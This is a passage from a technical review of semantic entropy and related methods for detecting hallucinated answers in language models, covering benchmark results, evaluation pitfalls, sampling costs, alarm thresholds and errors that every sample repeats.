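The 2023 version estimated entropy in a flawed way, averaging −log *p* over the groups with equal weight, however improbable each group was. This gives 1.51 for question A and, if both years turn up among the samples, 1.77 for question B, so the known fact looks less certain than the guess. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, point out that the average would be valid only if a program could sample groups directly,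 but it can sample only answers. Weighting each group by its probability, as in the formula above, raised the AUROC of OPT models on TriviaQA from 0.78–0.82 to 0.80–0.84. Farquhar and colleagues made the same change for their 2024 paper and fixed software errors that had lowered the earlier scores.

That paper, which appeared in *Nature*, is the main evidence for the method. Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat or instruction-following models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from five datasets:

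- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions;
- SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages;
- BioASQ, which covers the life sciences;
- NQ-Open, which contains real Google searches;
- SVAMP, which contains elementary word problems in mathematics.

The experiments used 400 test questions from each dataset without supporting passages, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. Each model generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 graded against the reference answer, and ten more at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. GPT-3.5 judged whether the sampled answers entailed each other.

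They compared semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy uses the probabilities of the exact wordings, adjusted for length. *P*(True) shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the main one is true, and reads off the probability of "true". Its prompt includes up to 20 solved examples. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset were:

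| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| *P*(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Naive entropy and semantic entropy use the same samples, so the gap of almost 0.1 between them comes from grouping by meaning. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order, which is far too often to certify an answer.

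The study also measured how accurate the remaining answers are when a system declines to answer the questions with the highest entropy. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, this accuracy was again highest with semantic entropy. This measure is closer to how an operator would use the score, but it depends more on how accurate the model was to begin with.

Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test also included other kinds of wrong answers, such as repeated errors. They further argue that confabulations must make up a large part of all errors, since embedding regression did worse even though it can in principle detect every kind of error. This second argument is weaker because the regression was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, so it may have scored lower only because it was a poor detector.

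### Checking the claims in a biography

A biography makes many claims, and two samples may agree on some of them and differ on others. Sampling a sentence again doesn't help much either, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about a career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions, in five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
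2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's suspicion score.

Suppose a history of the theatre in question A contains the claim that it opened in 1911. One of the questions might be "When did the theatre open?" If the three new answers are 1911, 1912 and 1909, they and the original claim form groups of 2, 1 and 1, and the entropy is 1.04. If all three repeat 1911, the entropy is 0. Asking directly also avoids SelfCheckGPT's problem with omissions.

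The grouping rule is looser here. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would share a group. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so if more than half of the answers to a question contained a word such as "unknown" or "unclear", the program set the entropy to its maximum.

The test used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in them, 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of *P*(True) and than simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. *P*(True) did slightly better only after the system had rejected the most suspect 20% of claims. The test shows that the procedure can work, but 45 false claims from one model are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. Checking also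 takes a lot of computation, with nearly 130 extra answers for an average biography of about seven claims. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

### Graded similarity in place of groups

Strict grouping treats any two answers as either the same or different, so "Granny Smith" is as far from "apple" as "house" is. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for degrees of similarity. The method builds a matrix of the similarities between pairs of answers, scales it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues, known in quantum physics as the von Neumann entropy.

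A case with two answers shows the effect. If their similarity is *k*, the scaled matrix and its eigenvalues are:

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1+k}{2},\ \frac{1-k}{2}$$

When *k* is 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, as for two separate groups. When *k* is 1, the entropy is 0, as for a single group. A similarity of 0.9, which might be reasonable for "1998" and "1 October 1998", gives an entropy of 0.20. A small error in judging similarity therefore changes the score slightly instead of moving an answer from one group to another. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure, in which answers from different groups have a similarity of 0.

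To fill in the matrix, they run the entailment classifier on every pair in both directions. Entailment counts as 1, a neutral verdict as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. A further step, called a heat kernel, spreads similarity along chains of related answers. They tested the method on 60 combinations of model and dataset, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and it beat semantic entropy in most of them. The AUROC figures for Llama 2 70B Chat were:

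| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | *P*(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the last column, *P*(True) did nearly as well as the new method on four of the five datasets and clearly better than semantic entropy. In the *Nature* study, it trailed semantic entropy by 0.09 on average. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that *P*(True) improved with model size, which may explain part of the difference. The grouping may explain more of it, because Nikitin and colleagues grouped answers with a small entailment classifier, while the *Nature* study used GPT-3.5. If so, some of the gain from graded similarity comes from making up for poor grouping, which a better entailment model could also fix.

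Two later methods also avoid strict groups. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) scores each answer by its similarity to all the others, within and between groups, and includes discrete semantic entropy as a special case. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Strict groups can depend on the order of the answers. If answer 2 matches answers 1 and 3, but those two don't match each other, starting with answer 1 gives two groups and starting with answer 2 gives one. Li and Du let each answer belong partly to several groups, so the order no longer matters.

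They also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has a setting for how much weight rare meanings receive. With strict groups and the setting that worked best in their tests, the entropy is the negative logarithm of the chance that two samples agree. That chance is 30% for question A, which gives 1.20, and about 94% for B and C, which gives 0.06. On four models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, their method was usually the best or second best of those they compared. Its accuracy was much worse with three samples and barely improved beyond ten.

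Similarity in topic is a poor substitute for entailment. Li and Du got their worst results when they relied almost entirely on sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are on similar subjects. "The theatre opened in 1911" and "The theatre opened in 1912" are nearly identical by that measure, although at most one is true.

### Searching for the answers that random draws miss

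Better grouping can't help with an answer that never appears among the samples. Ten sampled answers to question B or C include the less likely year only about 26% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues search for such alternatives instead of relying on chance to produce them.

Their method starts from one complete answer and ranks possible changes to single tokens. It favours a change if the old token matters to the sentence's meaning, if the new token would alter that meaning, and if the model gives the new token a reasonable probability. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" would change little, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" would change the claim. The model then completes the sentence from the new token. Because this search favours unusual answers, the method reduces their weight in the entropy to match how often ordinary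 sampling would produce them.

On CoQA, ten answers found in this way contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten random ones. The extra meanings hardly improved detection there. AUROC for OPT models was between 0.74 and 0.77 with either kind of sampling. On TriviaQA, the gain was at most 0.01. The improvement was large only on TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that invite common misconceptions, where AUROC rose from 0.78–0.90 to 0.88–0.96. The TruthfulQA figures need some caution, because an answer counted as right only if its wording was much closer to a true reference answer than to any false one. OPT models probably gave few such answers, and an AUROC based on few right answers is unstable.

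The search saves some compute, since the model doesn't have to rewrite the beginning of each answer. But it needs the model's token probabilities and a way to force a chosen token into the text, so it can be used in fewer settings than the discrete version.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and several right answers

Even a perfect estimate of semantic entropy wouldn't show why a model's answers differ. Take question A together with two requests from the discussion of SelfCheckGPT, and suppose that the model splits its answers evenly between the two Georgias and between four French rivers:

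| Question | Semantic entropy | Reason for the spread | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the theatre open? | 1.28 | The model doesn't know | Look it up or decline to answer |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | 0.69 | The question has two meanings | Ask which Georgia |
| Name a river in France | 1.39 | Many answers are right | Accept any of them |

The request for which every answer is right has the highest entropy. Researchers often call uncertainty from missing knowledge **epistemic** and uncertainty from the question or the data **aleatoric**, but papers use these terms inconsistently. Aichberger and colleagues call all semantic entropy aleatoric because it measures the randomness in one model's samples, while most work on ambiguity uses the word only for the second and third rows.

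One way to separate the causes is to clarify the question first. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes several more specific versions of the question and answers each one. The method attributes the average entropy within each version to missing knowledge, and the difference between versions to ambiguity. For the capital of Georgia, each clarified question has one answer, so the remaining entropy is 0 and the whole 0.69 comes from ambiguity. For the theatre, clarification changes nothing and all 1.28 remains. The method fails on "Name a river in France", which is already clear. Its entropy of 1.39 also remains, and the method would wrongly attribute it to missing knowledge.

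*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the answers to the clarified questions also depend on the model's knowledge. A model with knowledge of only one Georgia may answer "Atlanta" to both versions, which hides the ambiguity. Two clarifications of the theatre question that mean the same thing may produce 1911 and 1912, which suggests an ambiguity that isn't there. Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers, group the clarified questions by meaning and compute the entropy of those groups, in effect applying semantic entropy to the question. Across three benchmarks of ambiguous questions, one of them about images and one about database queries, this raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.609 to 0.633, with a quarter or less of the output tokens. Both figures are closer to guessing than to reliable detection, and the method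 explicitly excludes clear questions with several right answers.

It is less clear how much ambiguity harms error detection in practice. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which has both "anagram" and "dyslexia" as accepted answers. They found that high semantic entropy was associated with more errors on clear questions but was only weakly related to errors on ambiguous ones. They also cite a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that consistency-based measures are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only if the question itself leaves no uncertainty.

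However, models may often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, in which case the ambiguity adds little disagreement. In tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the semantic entropy of Llama-3.1-8B distinguished ambiguous from clear questions in AmbigQA, a set of real search queries, with an AUROC of only 0.54. *MAQA* (2024) found that questions with several right answers reduced the AUROC of error detectors significantly more than ambiguous questions did. It suggests that this is because most ambiguous questions still have a single expected answer, whereas a request to name a river has many right answers.

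Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous a question is and used its output to adjust the predicted risk of error. One of their examples is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising, are acceptable answers. Semantic entropy alone gave a predicted error risk of 73.8%, which the adjustment reduced to almost 0. They measured the benefit with a score that is 0 if a system rejects answers at random and 1 if it rejects every wrong answer first. For Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

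Ambiguity probably accounts for only part of that gain. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the classifier's estimates with the datasets' own ambiguity labels, the scores rose only to 0.47 and 0.67. They suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have done better because it received other measures of the model's uncertainty, which could help predict errors even on questions with a single clear meaning.

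## How accurately disagreement predicts error

In the *Nature* study, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Other tests have since produced figures from just below 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 0.97. Some of that variation comes from differences in the models, the questions and how researchers mark the answers.

### Three later tests

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, gave GPT-4o 1,670 questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private collection, so the model had probably not seen them in training. It answered each question ten times and was right about half the time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for **perplexity**, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability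 per token and is lower when the model gives the words of its answer higher probability. The test is not fully independent, because two of the researchers, Kossen and Gal, also worked on the *Nature* paper.

Three specialists then checked the answers to 105 of the questions. Measured against their judgments, semantic entropy scored 0.97 and perplexity 0.57. When all ten answers formed a single group, the specialists judged that group's answer right 90% of the time. When the answers formed two groups, they judged the larger group's answer right only 11% of the time. Yet the program grouped the answers without mistakes for only 30% of the questions, so the score can be useful even when the grouping is poor.

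The marking may have made semantic entropy look more accurate than it was. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), explains that semantic entropy was tested on whether it predicted the correctness of an answer from the largest group, while perplexity was tested on the answer with the lowest perplexity. If two groups tied for largest, the automatic marking counted the answer as wrong. Ten answers with ten different meanings were therefore always counted as an error, regardless of their content, and this rule creates some of the link between disagreement and error that the study set out to measure.

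*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for Mistral-7B. On questions held out from a pool of 7,617 drawn from seven datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.595 and a combination of scores modelled on SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579. Both were baselines for the paper's own detector, a classifier trained on 31 measurements, which scored 0.812. An answer counted as right if its sentence embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer. This test is rough, since a correct year inside a long sentence may fall short of the threshold while a wrong year in the right format may pass.

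Pooling datasets can also inflate a detector's score. Bera and colleagues' detector scored only 0.54 to 0.75 when they trained and tested it on each dataset separately. Smaller training sets may explain some of the gap, but error rates also ranged from 27% to 85% across the datasets, so a classifier could gain a lot by recognising which dataset a question came from. Suppose a model is wrong on 90% of one dataset and 10% of another of equal size. A detector that gives every answer in the first dataset the same high score and every answer in the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled questions, even though it does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

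*HalluScan* tested still smaller models, four with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and collected 600 answers with five further samples for each. Agreement between the samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy reached 0.527, but only after it was reversed so that *low* entropy counted as the warning. Used as intended, its AUROC would have been 0.473. *HalluScan* attributes this to small models converging on common misconceptions when they are wrong and varying more when they are right. It also reports 0.932 for self-consistency on multiple-choice science questions, but only five of those 200 answers were wrong.

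### Why the figures differ so much

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples share one meaning, so an error repeated in every sample can at best tie with a right answer. If a share *f* of a model's errors are unanimous, the AUROC therefore cannot exceed 1 − *f*/2, even if every right answer is unanimous and every other error shows some disagreement. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports this share for several datasets. It was 39% on AmbigQA, which limits the AUROC to about 0.81, and 99% on a set of financial summaries, which limits it to about 0.51. With the answers grouped that way, no change to the entropy formula could have made the method useful on the summaries, though a finer grouping might have separated some answers that were counted as sharing one meaning.

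The questions matter even when the model stays the same. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives these AUROCs for semantic entropy:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

For two of the three models, disagreement predicted error far better on trivia than on medicine. Trivia answers are usually names or dates, which a program can group easily, while medical answers may differ in ways that only matter to a specialist. That would fit the 30% success rate in the examination study. The AUROC in that study was also higher for very short answers (0.88) than for long ones (0.73), although there were few very short answers. Predicting errors in arithmetic can be harder still. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations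 in Generative Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on the word problems of GSM8K for one of its models.

Some kinds of question leave little room for sampled answers to disagree. Bera and colleagues got their worst results on yes-or-no questions, where answers can differ in only one way, and on unanswerable questions, for which Mistral-7B kept inventing answers without any sign of uncertainty.

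### Who decides that an answer is wrong

An AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and a program usually labels the answers as right or wrong. Many studies have used **ROUGE-L**, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The score combines the fraction of the answer's words and the fraction of the reference's words that this sequence covers. Researchers often count an answer as right if it scores above 0.3. With the reference "in 1911", the wrong answer "in 1912" scores 0.5 and is counted as right. The correct answer "The theatre first opened its doors to the public in 1911" scores only 0.17 if the reference is just "1911", so it is counted as wrong.

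*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) took answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions in NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and graded them twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the detectors. EigenScore measures disagreement in the model's internal activations instead of in its text.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
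|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore beats semantic entropy on both models when answers are marked by word overlap (ROUGE-L), but the order reverses when the judge marks them. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered perplexity's score with Mistral on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.584, the largest single drop. To test which method was more reliable, the researchers had three people check 200 answers, with extra weight on cases where the methods conflicted. The judge's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14.

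Answer length causes much of the problem. ROUGE-L gives long answers lower scores, and several detectors also rate them as more likely to be hallucinated, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to whether the answers are true. When the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no content, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random marking errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5 without favouring any detector, while errors that depend on something the detector also responds to, such as answer length, systematically raise or lower its score. Collecting more data does not remove this bias. They also compared seven ways of marking answers across four models, four datasets and eight detectors, and had human annotators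 check 450 answers. Model judges agreed most closely with the annotators, and their marks depended least on answer length.

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length predicted errors well when answers were graded by word overlap, but was the worst predictor when a model graded them. In *The Illusion of Progress*, which used a model judge, the average length of several samples scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. These results conflict less than they seem to, because even in the second study the length of a single answer did worse than the average, and for Llama it was the weakest detector tested. That study also counted refusals as errors, and a refusal is often longer than a two-word answer.

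Random marking errors still make a good detector look mediocre. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the AUROC that researchers would measure if each label had a probability *p* of being wrong:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. This assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common, and the measured AUROC drops further when wrong answers are rare. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, half of those labelled wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.65.

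A model judge makes such errors too, and may mark the same answer differently when run again. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with one judge the measured AUROC has a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many of the published gaps between methods. Averaging the results from four judges roughly halves that deviation. They also showed that a researcher could easily make a detector look better by choosing how answers are marked. Perplexity was among the three best detectors in 12.5% of comparisons when they averaged over several judges, and in 44% when they chose the marking method that favored it most. For semantic entropy without length adjustment, the figure rose from 12.5% to 33%.

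Human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined summaries on which the original annotators had disagreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini. The two reviewers often sided with the models, especially when a model pointed to specific evidence, though seeing that evidence may have swayed them.

The AUROC also depends on which answer is marked. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found higher AUROCs for semantic entropy when it marked the most probable meaning among the samples than when it marked a separate greedy answer. The lower figure is the relevant one for a user who receives the greedy answer. The difference may not always be large. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) found a similar pattern whether it marked greedy or sampled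 answers, but it compared them on only 50 prompts.

AUROC and AUC-PR can rank the same results in opposite orders. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than on MedicalQA but a lower AUC-PR, 0.77 compared with 0.87. The model was wrong on 36% of the trivia questions and 78% of the medical ones, and a random detector's AUC-PR would be about the same as those error rates. The 0.87 on MedicalQA is therefore only slightly better than the 0.78 expected by chance.

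### How many samples, and at what temperature

A few samples reveal most of the disagreement in a model's answers. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and a different answer 20% of the time. Two samples will differ 32% of the time. Five samples will contain both answers 67% of the time, ten samples 89%, and twenty samples 99%, so the second ten samples add much less than the first ten.

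Experiments also show that the benefit of adding samples levels off. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) applied a version of semantic entropy to models that write commands for other software. Going from 10 to 30 samples raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 samples were no better than 30. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that most of the gain came by about 15 samples.

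Temperature has a larger effect. When Penny-Dimri and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.71 and the discrete version's fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. In one comparison in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy scored 0.548 at a temperature of 0.3, barely better than guessing, and 0.773 at 1.4. For function calls, scores were up to 0.09 lower at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.0, and up to 0.04 higher at 1.5, but the gain disappeared at still higher temperatures.

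The invented questions from earlier show why there is a best range. Question A is the guess between four years and question B is the known fact:

| Temperature | Chance that two samples differ on A | Chance that two samples differ on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | Almost 0% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 16% |

At a temperature of 0.2, two samples usually agree even on the guess, so a small set of samples may show no disagreement. Above 1.0, disagreement on the guess hardly increases, but samples start to disagree on the known fact too. The best temperature depends on the model. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 with the older OPT models, while the image models in *Visual Semantic Entropy* did best between 0.8 and 1.0.

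### What the extra samples cost

With ten samples, semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. A server can generate the samples in parallel, so the user need not wait ten times as long.

Detectors that use less computation may be almost as accurate. In a test of computational requirements, Bera and colleagues' detector scored 0.789 in its full form, with 30 calls to the model per question, and 0.780 with five calls and four measurements. *HalluScan* proposes sending only the riskier questions to the detectors that need samples and checking the rest with a small classifier. The best of its detectors reached an AUROC of 0.688 over all 600 answers. *HalluScan* estimates that its proposal would reduce computation by a factor of about 1.7 and lower the AUROC to 0.634. In the function-calling tests, semantic entropy with extra samples or a better temperature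 performed little better than a score computed from a single answer.

Sampling takes much more compute with reasoning models, because every sample includes a new chain of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. Eight samples at that limit would use 480,000 tokens to check one answer, even if that answer is a single number.

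### Reasoning models and frontier models

Del and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, three open reasoning models, on 17 sets of questions. They used the majority's share of the samples as the confidence score. Its average AUROC was:

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Science, engineering and economics | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
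| Humanities, law, business and other | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Disagreement still helps predict error in these models, but two samples are a weak test. Asking the model once how confident it was worked better. Combining that stated confidence with the agreement between two samples did better still, scoring 0.842 for mathematics, 0.802 for the sciences and 0.749 for the other subjects. In every subject, the combination beat eight samples of either signal alone.

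Agreement sometimes predicts correctness less well than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, agreement between eight samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of only 0.60. Del and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with equal token use, and found that agreement was a much weaker sign of a right answer at high effort. They suggest that a reasoning model may consider and reject several answers within one chain, so less of its uncertainty shows up as differences between final answers.

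There is very little evidence on the most capable models. Del and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic benchmark of how these signals change with the number of samples in reasoning models, but none of the three models they tested has more than about 30 billion parameters. Among commercial models, the examination study used GPT-4o, while Ding's study and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* included GPT-4.1. Neither model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and stronger models have since replaced both. None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026, so it would be unsafe to assume that the figures apply to them.

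### From AUROC to false alarms

An operator has to choose a score above which the system flags an answer, and an AUROC does not show what fraction of the flagged answers will be wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the operator picks a threshold that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.78 can do this if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The system then flags 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only one flagged answer in four is wrong.

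Flagging answers can still be useful. A reviewer who checks the 240 flagged answers finds 60 errors, whereas 240 answers picked at random would contain about 24. About 5% of the 760 unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. But if the system refuses to show flagged answers, it withholds three correct answers for every wrong one.

The same detector looks very different when errors are more or less common:

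| Wrong answers per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Errors among answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 25% | 40 of 760 (5%) |
| 20 | 12 | 196 | 6% | 8 of 792 (1%) |

The error rate in the first row is about that of GPT-4o in the examination study. Most flagged answers in that row are wrong, but so are a third of the unflagged ones, which is far too many for medical use. In the last row, unflagged answers are reliable, but only about one flagged answer in 17 is wrong, so a reviewer might soon stop paying attention.

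A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. With 100 errors per 1,000 answers and the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 5% of right answers catches about 29% of the errors. The system then flags 29 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so about two in five flags are correct, but it misses 71 errors instead of 40.

A threshold that works on one kind of question may be useless on another. *HalluScan* set thresholds on TruthfulQA, where its small models were wrong 93% of the time, and applied them to the multiple-choice science questions, where they were wrong 2.5% of the time. It scored six detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average F1 was 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on the science questions. Even the 0.85 is below the 0.96 that flagging every TruthfulQA answer would have scored. To set a useful threshold, an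 operator needs a sample of marked answers to questions the system's own users ask, and a new sample whenever the model or the questions change.

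## Arbitrary errors and errors repeated in every sample

Some wrong answers will pass at any threshold because every sample repeats them. Drawing more samples does little to expose these errors, and grouping the samples better does nothing. How much they matter depends on how common they are and whether another method can find them.

### From agreement to correctness

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) states the premise behind self-consistency: a complex problem has several routes to its one right answer, while errors scatter. How far agreement then supports an answer depends on how often wrong answers agree too. Suppose a model is right with probability *r*, and its samples all agree with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. Then

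$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)\,b}$$

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its samples agree on 90% of its right answers. If they agree on only 10% of its wrong answers, a unanimous answer is right 95% of the time. That falls to 81% if they agree on half of its wrong answers, and to 70% if they agree on 90% of them. In the last case, agreement carries no information about whether an answer is right, because 70% is the model's overall accuracy.

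Agreement shows only that the model's answer distribution is concentrated. Knowledge can concentrate it, but so can a mistake that many training texts repeat. When Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, they excluded common misconceptions, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning from their definition of confabulation. They also wrote that semantic entropy does not guarantee factuality. Farquhar said in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, a University of Oxford news release about the paper, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Farquhar considers confident, systematic failures the most dangerous failures of AI.

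*Rethinking Hallucinations* illustrates both kinds of error with a medical question about a pregnant patient being tested for Lyme disease. Two versions of Llama 3 8B answered it wrongly. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the base model changed its answer, so someone who asked more than once would have had some warning. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. Whole test sets can differ in the same way. Models scored between about 25% and 30% on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, but their errors were mostly stable on TruthfulQA and mostly erratic on Med-HALT.

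Commercial models also repeat errors. In Ding's study of a graduate course, each member wrote a separate prompt, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every member who tried the question. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Ding also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20%. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they fit the earlier comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

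### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. They classed an error as repeated if 15 samples matched. Larger models made about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors.

Suppose that on 1,000 questions a small model makes 300 arbitrary errors and 100 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. Repeated errors make up a quarter of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's, so the highest AUROC that semantic entropy could reach falls from about 0.88 to 0.75. This makes the larger model's remaining errors harder to detect, but its unanimous answers are still slightly more reliable. If the samples agree on 90% of right answers in both models, 16% of the small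 model's unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the larger model's.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired equal numbers of repeated and other errors with equal numbers of right answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The averages over the four models and two datasets, calculated from the published figures, are:

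| Detector | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| *P*(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

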